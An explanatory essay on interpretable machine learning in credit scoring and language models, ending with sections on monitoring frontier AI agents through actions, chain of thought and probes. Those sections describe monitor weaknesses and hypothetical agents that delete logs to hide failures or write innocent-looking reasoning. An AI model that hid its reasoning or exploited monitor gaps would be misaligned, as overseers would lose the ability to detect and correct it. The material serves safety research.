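Amendments that took effect in July moved the start date for these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The German trade publication IT Finanzmagazin, in *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), reports that the professional association ISACA is urging lenders to test their models for bias now, because retraining takes months. The Act does not ban opaque models. It requires that users can interpret the output, but does not specify whether an explanation layer is sufficient.

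### The FICO challenge

In 2017 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, started a public competition with several universities and Google. FICO provided about 10,000 anonymised records of people with home equity credit lines, each with 23 inputs from credit files. Contestants had to build a black-box model to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years, and then explain the model.

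A team led by Rudin at Duke University decided not to build a black box. It sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and recent credit applications, and gave each group its own small scorecard. The model first converts the points in each group *k* to a partial risk:

*r*ₖ = σ(*b*ₖ + points in group *k*)

It then combines the partial risks:

risk = σ(*b* + Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ)

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), the same formula as for the Broward County points table. Training determines the constants *b* and *b*ₖ, the points and the weights *w*ₖ. A loan officer can look at the ten partial risks, find the highest and open its scorecard to see why. The team put the model online so that people could change the inputs and follow every step.

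The model was right for about 74 per cent of test cases, about the same as the boosted trees and neural networks the team had tried. On TabArena's home equity dataset, a cleaned version of the same records, the readable additive model also nearly matched the best opaque model.

Although the contest was about explaining black boxes, two of the most successful entries didn't contain one. The judges gave first prize to a team from IBM Research that had submitted a short, readable set of if-then rules. FICO evaluated the entries separately and gave an award to the Duke team, whose model was also readable.

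However, the data favoured simple models. One of the 23 inputs was a summary risk score, which already combined much of the information in a person's credit history. Slightly over half of the people in the data had fallen badly behind on payments, far more than in an ordinary loan portfolio. The result shows that a readable model can match opaque ones on well-prepared credit-file data, but a lender that wants to use thousands of raw bank transactions has a harder problem.

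### Testing explanation tools on credit models

For lenders that do use opaque models, the best test of explanation layers comes from FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess at Stanford University. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), they evaluated tools from seven companies along with free ones, including LIME and SHAP. They used American credit-bureau data to train models that predicted who would default on a credit card, ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks. For refusal notices, they asked three questions:

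| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Do the inputs that the tool names really drive this applicant's predicted risk? |
| Consistency | Do different tools name the same inputs for the same applicant? |
| Usability | Would changing those inputs get her approved? |

To measure fidelity, the researchers changed the inputs a tool had named and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed randomly chosen inputs. The better tools passed this test, even on complex models, but the researchers concluded that no single tool was best for every purpose.

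The tools did less well on the other two measures. They often named different inputs for the same applicant, as did the explanation methods in Krishna and colleagues' study. Credit data contain many overlapping inputs, such as total card debt and the share of the credit limit in use, so two tools can each name an input that matters and still disagree. Changing the few inputs listed in a notice was usually not enough to get a refused applicant approved.

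This is better news for lenders than critics of explanation layers might expect, since a good tool can name inputs that matter, and Regulation B does not require lenders to tell applicants how to get approved. But a tool only has to beat random inputs to pass, so it could still leave out the most important reason or, as in the example of the missed payment, the only one the applicant can do anything about. A lender would need to run the same kind of test on its own model before relying on the result.

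In the study, automated searches also found models with smaller gaps between groups and little loss of accuracy. They did better than the older approach of removing inputs that correlate with race. SolasAI, one of the companies now suing over Regulation B, supplied one of the study's tools and sells software for such searches, so it has both relevant experience and a commercial interest in the effects test.

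### More approvals at the same risk

Lenders defend opaque models mainly by arguing that a more accurate model lets them approve more people without more defaults. Their best-known example is Upstart, an online lender whose model uses machine learning and unconventional inputs such as education and work history. In 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had reported under an agreement with the agency. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate on its approved loans was 16 per cent lower.

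These figures compare two models that differ in their data as well as their algorithms, so they can't show how many of the extra approvals Upstart would have kept with an additive model that used the same inputs. Upstart also ran the comparison itself, and nobody can observe whether people both models refused would have repaid.

The accuracy gaps on public data give an idea of how much the algorithm alone could contribute. Take the earlier invented lender again, with 100,000 applicants, 5,000 of whom would default, and the same bell-curve assumption. The opaque model has an AUC of 0.80, and the other two are as far behind it as on the home equity data. Each model approves as many people as it can while keeping defaults at 3.04 per cent of approved loans:

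| Model | AUC | People approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.785 | 86,290 |
| Additive model | 0.798 | 87,950 |
| Opaque model | 0.800 | 88,180 |

The lender could approve about 1,900 more people by switching from logistic regression to the opaque model. It could approve about 1,700 of them with the additive model and still read the reasons for each decision from the model's curves. The other 200 or so have a real interest in the opaque model because only it would approve them, and there would be more of them in data on which additive models do worse. But lenders who defend opaque models by comparing them with logistic regression overstate the benefit of opacity, since an additive model can provide most of the same gain.

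The gains may also be shared unequally between racial groups. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared logistic regression with a random forest on millions of American mortgages. The random forest was more accurate, but it was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others. Most of this difference arose because the random forest could fit more complicated patterns, not because it inferred race from other inputs. Removing race from the data would therefore not have prevented it.

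Better data might help these borrowers more than better algorithms. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that credit scores were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their credit files contained less information, and no algorithm can recover repayments that were never recorded. A lender can add records of rent or bank balances to either kind of model, although the Federal Reserve warns that these inputs can act as proxies. With an additive model, staff could at least check whether the curve for each new input makes sense.

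### Monitoring language models from the inside

Banks also use language models, for example to summarise documents and answer customers' questions, and nobody can turn these into scorecards. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, propose monitoring these models with *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what a network's internal parts compute. In *Beyond the black box* (2026), they present it as a way to identify and locate changes in how a model works. They also discuss using it for monitoring in a podcast with Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

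One common technique in this field, *activation patching*, copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Suppose a bank's language model drafts recommendations on loans. For the same file, the probability of a favourable draft is 70 per cent when the applicant has name A and 60 per cent with name B. An analyst runs the model with name B, but replaces the values in one layer with those from the run with name A. She then calculates

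share of the gap = (result after the swap − result with B) / (result with A − result with B)

If the probability rises to 68 per cent, the share is (68 − 60) / (70 − 60), or 80 per cent, so most of the name's effect passes through the values she copied. She could repeat the test after every update and raise an alarm if the effect grew or moved to a different part of the network.

This test changes the model's internal values and measures the result, whereas a probe may find information that the model never uses. The swap can still create a combination of internal values that no real application would produce, so it may fail the validity condition. The bank could discover the bias by comparing the drafts for the two names, but the swap also locates the cause, which helps developers correct the model and check whether the correction worked.

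To do any of this, the bank needs access to the model's internals. It has that access if it runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but usually not if it rents one over the internet, where it can monitor only inputs and outputs. If the bank let a language model decide on loans, it couldn't use an alarm about one of the model's layers to write a refusal notice. It would still have to work out which facts about the applicant had counted against her, probably by changing them one at a time and rerunning the model.

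## Neural networks and language models built to be interpretable

Ordinary training does not tie a neural network's internal values to facts that people recognise, so an alarm about one of its layers is hard to turn into a reason for a refusal. Some designers therefore train networks in which certain internal values represent named things and help produce the output. This could bring some of the advantages of a scorecard to photographs and text, where a separate curve for every input would be useless because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

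### Concept bottlenecks

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models* in 2020. Such a network has a layer whose units stand for concepts that people named beforehand, and it has to make its prediction from those units alone:

image → concepts → prediction

One of their examples was grading arthritis from knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs. Every training image needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final grade, because training minimises two losses:

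total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The first term is small when the grade is right, and the second is small when the units match the concept labels. The designer chooses λ to set how much the concept labels count.

Suppose the last step of an invented model is

severity = 0.5 + 1.5 × bone spurs + 2 × narrowed joint

For one X-ray, the network gives bone spurs a value of 0.2 and the narrowed joint 0.9, so it predicts a severity of 2.6. When a doctor who can see a spur changes the first value to 1, the predicted severity rises to 3.8. She couldn't have corrected the answer with a heat map, even if it had highlighted the same part of the knee. The step from pixels to concepts is still opaque, so she can't tell why the network missed the spur.

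### Leakage

A unit can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose older people in the training data have worse arthritis for reasons that the two concepts don't cover. Training can then lower the prediction loss by giving people without bone spurs a value of 0.1 if they are under 60 and 0.3 if they are older. Both values count as "no spurs" because they are below 0.5, so a check against the labels finds no mistake. But the older person's predicted severity is 0.3 points higher (1.5 × 0.2). If a doctor sets the value to 0 because she sees no spurs, she also unknowingly deletes the information about age.

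Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the two halves separately, so that the second half learns from the true labels and training does not favor hiding age in the first. The model then cannot use information that the named concepts leave out. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) identify this as a common reason why strict bottlenecks are less accurate in their survey of interpretable designs, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. *Hybrid* bottlenecks add a side channel for the missing information. This recovers accuracy, but part of the prediction bypasses the named concepts, and a reader needs to know how large that part is.

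### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs used a hybrid bottleneck in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues describe in detail. Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over many steps, beginning with the one it is most confident about. Most language models instead write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right.

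The main network has 32 layers and produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, for each position in the text. An ordinary model would turn *h* directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

*h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has a fixed direction, which is itself a list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it is present. Because the last step is linear, the score for a token *y* is also a sum:

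score(*y*) = Σ *k*ᵢ (*K*ᵢ · *W*ᵧ) + Σ *u*ⱼ (*U*ⱼ · *W*ᵧ) + ε · *W*ᵧ

Here *k*ᵢ and *K*ᵢ are the activation and direction of a named concept, *u*ⱼ and *U*ⱼ are those of an unnamed one, ε is the residual, and *W*ᵧ holds the weights for token *y*. In an invented example, the token "bail" has a score of 6.4, of which 2.1 comes from the concept "criminal courts", 0.4 from "formal tone", 3.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.9 from the residual. Setting the activation of "criminal courts" to zero, with everything else unchanged, lowers the score by exactly 2.1. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so a person can read the whole list.

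Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if training makes it meet five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change, within a set tolerance |
| Validity | Training covered this kind of change |
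| Interpretation | The description of each variable matches what it represents |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest |

Agreement and validity are the two conditions for faithfulness. The sum guarantees nativeness, as well as agreement when someone changes a concept's activation and keeps the other parts fixed. It doesn't guarantee the last two conditions. A unit called "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the sum would still correctly predict the effect of switching the unit off. The residual is whatever is left over, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing.

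Guide Labs relies on the blanks to meet the validity condition for the words in a prompt. The model is trained to guess blanked-out tokens, so a prompt with a blanked word resembles its training inputs. But integrated gradients, the method Madsen and colleagues use to score the words, also runs the model on mixtures of a blank and a word, such as 30 per cent blank and 70 per cent word. These mixtures never occur in training, so the scores meet the condition less well than scores from simply replacing a word with a blank would.

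### A library of 33,732 concepts

Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs used language models to build the concept library:

1. A language model attached tags to 44 million short passages, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and further steps merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained.
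3. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to text and labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

Mistakes in any of these steps end up in the labels. When another language model rated the assigned concepts on new passages, the average was 2.94 on a scale where 1 means absent, 3 moderately present and 5 central to the text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 0.962. If the correct answers for that test came from the same labelling model, the AUC measures how well Steerling-8B reproduces the labels, including the wrong ones.

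The labels also apply to whole passages rather than individual words, so a unit can match its label without being clearly active at any token. For example, if the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 at each of 20 tokens, the probability used in training that the concept appears somewhere in the passage is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20).

To find out whether the concepts make sense to people, the researchers showed nine annotators the words most typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. In 55 per cent of the responses the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 per cent they were incoherent. For 34 of these concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. So the names suit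 the labelled text. To check whether they also suit the units in the finished model, the researchers used a language model rather than people. It compared each name with the tokens that the unit favours most and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

Most of the concepts are topics. Over a third belong to science, and only about eight labels are specifically relevant to alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its developers intend. If such a model drafted a loan refusal, its main concepts might be "consumer credit" and "formal tone", which could be accurate but wouldn't help the applicant. A lender would have to add concepts such as "recent missed payment" and train the model on them.

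### The price of the concept module

Madsen and colleagues trained small left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the concept module and fitted curves of the form

loss = *a* × *C*^α

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows:

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 |
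| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

For left-to-right models, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 13 per cent without concepts and 15 per cent with them. The researchers conclude that interpretability worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale. They don't claim that models with concepts really improve faster. The library is the same size in every model, so the module takes up about 89 per cent of the smallest model's parameters, a disadvantage that larger models don't have.

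The module accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and would account for under 1 per cent in a frontier model if the concept library stayed the same size. But Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would add about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly the size of Steerling-8B itself. The developers could compress the named concepts, as they already do with the unnamed ones.

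The evidence on scale is also limited. Madsen and colleagues say their experiments cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the target budgets span a 17-fold range for the models without concepts and a 31-fold range for those with them. Steerling-8B used about 760 times as much compute as the largest budget without concepts, and there is no matching model without the module. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly better than its actual loss of 2.72. The tests stop at 8 billion parameters, so the claim about frontier models is an extrapolation.

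On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8 per cent. These six ranged from 48.2 per cent for LLaMA 2 to 67.3 per cent for OLMo 2. Steerling-8B's average is about 11 per cent lower than theirs in relative terms, close to the gap of roughly 10 per cent that the researchers report. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 per cent for five of the other models, a relative gap of about 26 per cent.

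The models also differ in compute and data, so these gaps don't show how much performance is lost by making a model interpretable. Some of Steerling-8B's problems had causes other than interpretability. Late in the main training run, the training program blanked out too much of the text, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics and code. Extra training fixed much of the damage, but these problems may still have lowered the final scores.

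### Named and unnamed concepts

According to Madsen and colleagues, concepts contribute 87.6 per cent of Steerling-8B's scores before instruction training and 89.3 per cent after. But these figures combine the 33,732 named concepts with 101,196 that had no names before training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 concepts that the model discovered. People can name such concepts only by studying the trained model, so the names have the same weakness as other post-hoc explanations, even though each concept's contribution to the output is exact.

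The researchers calculate the contribution as

( |named| + |unnamed| ) / ( |named| + |unnamed| + |residual| )

which would be the same if the named concepts did nearly all the work or almost none of it. There are some reasons to think that the unnamed share is large. For each token, the model can use four times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. If all of them contributed equally, the named ones would account for a fifth of the 87.6 per cent, or about 17.5 per cent. Training also pushes the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out, so the total could be high even if the named concepts did little. In a smaller test model, compressing only the unnamed concepts lowered the total from about 90 to 80 per cent.

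The 17.5 per cent is only a rough guide, because a named concept may matter more than an unnamed one. But an auditor needs to know the named share, and the headline figure could be several times higher than that.

The formula also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the score is 2. The formula gives the named and unnamed concepts together 90 per cent of the credit (9 out of 10), but removing the residual would halve the score.

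Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model only slightly changes its scores on several benchmarks. Training a model without a residual lowers performance more. In a smaller test, a model trained without one scored about 31 per cent on a benchmark of everyday reasoning, compared with 36 per cent for a model trained with one. The residual may be more useful during training than afterwards.

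Leakage also remains possible. Early in training, the program often replaced the model's own concept activations with the labels, much as Koh and colleagues had done. It later phased this out because labels aren't available when people use the model. Instruction training then raised the measured overlap between named and unnamed concepts from 1.55 to 2.86, where zero means no linear overlap.

### What happens before the concept module

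The concept module comes after all 32 layers of the main network, so it shows which concepts contribute to the next token but not the reasoning in those layers. Suppose a model compares an applicant's income with her debts and refuses the loan. It has finished the comparison by the time it writes "declined", and the list of concepts may not include income. If an AI agent worked out a harmful plan in its earlier layers, a reader of the list would notice only if a named concept represented the plan and affected the words the agent wrote. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

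In an online discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one commenter worried that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The design rules out concepts having no effect at all, since every active concept enters the score. But a concept can affect the output and still have a misleading name, or only pass on a decision that earlier layers have already made.

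The researchers also tested whether people can change the model's behaviour through its concepts. They used *steering*, which adds a concept's direction to the network's internal values so that the text turns to that subject. At the end of the main training run, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better overall, scoring 1.156 out of 2 for relevance and writing quality combined, compared with 1.020 for steering. Training had not included such additions, so this use of the concepts failed the researchers' own validity condition. After they added steering to the training, its score rose to 1.148, about the same as the earlier score for prompting.

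Julius Adebayo, the chief executive of Guide Labs, supervised this work. He also led the tests of saliency maps on networks with random weights. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse engineering finished models has not produced systems that people can reliably steer and understand. Guide Labs sells an alternative to that approach, so outside tests would be especially valuable, most of all a measurement of the named concepts' share.

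### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the inner computation readable as well. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, worked with transformers, the usual type of network for language models. Almost all the weights in an ordinary transformer differ from zero, so each neuron interacts with a great many other parts. The researchers removed most of these connections during training:

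1. Start with an ordinary network and update its weights as usual.
2. After each update, keep only the largest weights in every weight matrix and set the others to zero.
3. Gradually reduce the number kept, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, the set of parts that could do the task alone, by freezing as many other parts as possible at their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent (e^−0.15). The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When the researchers froze the circuit instead and left the rest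 of the network intact, performance dropped severely, so the models did depend on these parts.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which copies information from one place in the text to another, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then closes the string with the same type of mark that opened it.

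Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. For example, two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. The researchers tried long lists, and the model failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. As with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, people found a fault by reading a model, and this time that also helped them find it in models they couldn't read.

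The researchers traced three tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. For the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could give only a partly readable account. Their test also has a weakness, because it freezes parts of the model at average values, a combination that may never occur in normal use. They acknowledge that only a stricter test could fully establish that the circuits are faithful.

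The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger networks with the same number of non-zero weights were more capable and easier to read, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that it won't be feasible to train frontier models this way. They would instead like to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for the same patterns in larger models. They also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

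A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

### Other designs

Steerling-8B has a readable last step in a fairly large model, while the sparse transformers are readable further inside but tiny. Gao, Meng and colleagues' survey divides the wider field into five approaches:

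| Approach | Example | What people can inspect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent functions | Additive models | Curves for single inputs or pairs | Less flexible |
| Named concepts | Concept bottlenecks | Units with human names | Needs labels and can lose information |
| Separable representations | Backpack language models | The different senses of each word | Senses can only be added together |
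| Explicit modules | Mixtures of experts | Which module handled an input | Complicated training |
| Sparsity | Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits | Expensive training |

A Backpack model stores several fixed lists of numbers for each word, one for each sense, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. People can edit one sense of a word without retraining the model. But the weights are set according to the context by a separate network, which is as hard to follow as the layers before Steerling-8B's concept module.

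Mixture-of-experts models send each input to a few of their many modules. Knowing which module handled an input is informative only if that module has a recognisable function, but ordinary training distributes inputs evenly without regard to meaning. Some newer designs assign modules to particular tasks or families of languages. Others use hundreds of thousands of very small modules, in the hope that each will do only one thing.

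Gao, Meng and colleagues find that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. The field also lacks an accepted measure of interpretability. Connections are easy to count, but a network with few of them can still contain units that people can't interpret.

### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Much of the work on interpretable designs assumes that ordinary networks are hard to read because each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. This mixing may lessen as networks grow. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 research by Dravid and colleagues in which certain recurring groups of neurons responded more selectively in larger models and came closer to having a single meaning.

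If most neurons in frontier models turned out to have one main job, developers could read parts of their existing networks without sparse training or a library of labels. That would weaken the case for redesigning the networks, but it wouldn't make whole computations readable. If 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, a computation that used 20 neurons picked at random would have only about a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of using only neurons with one main job.

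People would also have to understand the connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* included an ordinary model, Pythia-70m, in its comparison, and few of that model's weights had an explanation of their own. An ordinary network's connections could therefore be unreadable even if its neurons were readable. Someone who knew only what the two quotation-mark neurons respond to could not tell that the model uses them to close a string. She would have to follow the connections to the attention head to learn that, and an ordinary model would have far more connections to follow.

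## Monitoring frontier models

Nobody can yet follow all the connections inside a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its time, so developers rely on monitors to notice when it does something wrong. This is harder than monitoring a credit model because many frontier models now work as *agents*, which run commands, browse the web and send messages, and a single task can involve thousands of actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it works as intended.

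### Actions, reasoning and internals

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software deletes a log file. The record of its actions shows the deletion, which could be routine cleanup. Its chain of thought might reveal that it deleted the file because the log recorded a failed test. A probe might give its internal activations a high score for deception without indicating what the deception was about.

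| Evidence | Cost | What a monitor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as commands and messages | A person or a model has to check the whole record | Harmful actions that look like normal work |
| Chain of thought | More text to check, and the developer has to keep it and share it | Reasoning that the model never wrote down or described misleadingly |
| Internal activations | Little computing, but access to the network and labelled examples | Problems unlike the examples used to train the probe |

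*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, describes chain of thought as the most informative of these signals at present. Actions provide a minimum level of oversight where harm is obvious from the action itself. Methods that examine a model's internals are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) likewise reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

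Developers combine these sources of evidence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, the layers the company uses on its internal traffic: probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and people who respond. This order saves money if each layer passes on only suspicious-looking cases, but then a case the probes miss may never reach a more careful monitor.

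### A language model as the monitor

Developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The process usually has four steps:

1. Software records the agent's task, its actions and, if available, its chain of thought in a transcript.
2. The monitoring model receives the transcript with instructions on what to look for.
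3. It returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that someone should flag the transcript.
4. If the number is above a threshold, the software blocks the next action or alerts a person.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, used a monitor like this in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). The agents worked on six main tasks, which would take people between two minutes and four hours. In some runs the agent also had a side task, and the monitor received the instructions for the main task only. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 per cent of the runs without a side task. This is sensible for comparing models, but an operator with 10,000 harmless runs a day would get 500 false alarms.

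Checking everything with a comparably capable model could also double the cost of running the agent. If the monitor takes two seconds to approve each action before it runs, the agent spends almost three hours waiting during a task with 5,000 actions. The operator can avoid this delay by checking transcripts afterwards, but by then it is too late to prevent harm.

The monitor may not have to be as capable as the agent. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weaker model became better at monitoring a stronger one when given more computing time. The extra time helped more when the weaker model also had the agent's chain of thought.

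### Probes in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a much cheaper monitor, which Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. As Gemini processes a prompt, it calculates a list of internal values *x* for every token anyway, so a probe only has to do a small extra calculation with them. The simplest version averages over all *n* tokens:

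score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b*

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe flags a prompt when the score is above a threshold.

Averaging fails when a very long prompt contains a short harmful request. Suppose 50 tokens score 10 each, the other 899,950 score −1, and *b* and the threshold are both zero. The average is about −0.999, so the probe doesn't flag the prompt. The researchers' preferred probe instead calculates a weighted average for each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest, which is 10 here.

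They compared this probe with the simple one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to classify the same prompts:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preferred probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
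| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.0% | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The preferred probe performs almost as well overall as the language model and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But it missed about twice as many of the attacks that developed over a conversation as the language model did. This hardly affects the overall score, which weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are so rare.

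Combining the probe with the language model gave the best results. The probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to the language model, much as uncertain cases go to people under Chow's rule. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

Google DeepMind used these findings when it added probes to the public version of Gemini. The error rates come from test prompts, including attacks written by experts or generated by software, so the rates for real attackers may differ. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that determined attackers can still get past monitors of this kind. The study covers only what users ask for. A probe that detects an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it is harder to train and test, because experts can write thousands of harmful requests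 but developers have far fewer real examples of such behavior.

### Why models have needed written steps

Chain of thought is useful evidence because a language model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down. An ordinary transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers once. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer can look up one person's manager in a staff list. A model with 50 layers can then follow a chain of 50 managers before it writes anything. To follow a chain of 200, it has to write down intermediate names, which anyone with access to the text can see.

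When a problem is hard enough, a model has to do some of its reasoning in the text it writes. That text can still be unfaithful, because the model can leave out steps it can compute within its layers, and on an easy task it may not need the text at all. But if an agent writes that it should delete a log before anyone sees it, an alarm is justified even if that sentence is only part of the reason for the deletion.

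The absence of suspicious sentences in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than their presence. It is reassuring only if the model couldn't have planned the harmful action without writing about it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. How much a monitor can rely on the text therefore depends on how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and on how well it can control what it writes.

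### From the 2025 warning to the May 2026 report

In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI. They called monitoring the chain of thought promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They warned that the ability to monitor it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

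Training is one reason for this fragility. If a developer rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to write such reasoning without behaving any better. OpenAI says it is committed to not putting this kind of pressure directly on its frontier models' reasoning.

Early measurements were encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the time. Developers could also replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would require more computing overall. Like interpretability, monitorability can therefore involve a tradeoff, though with computing rather than accuracy.

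In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how well models can control their reasoning text. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by taking questions from existing tests and adding an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The 13 models they tested followed the instruction 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of the time. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to do so.

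Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and in one small model it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it slightly. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point. It also pointed out that following a user's instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for the main concern, whether a model with a bad goal of its own could keep that goal out of its reasoning. The researchers didn't know why control was so low or whether that would last, so they recommended repeating the test as an early warning.

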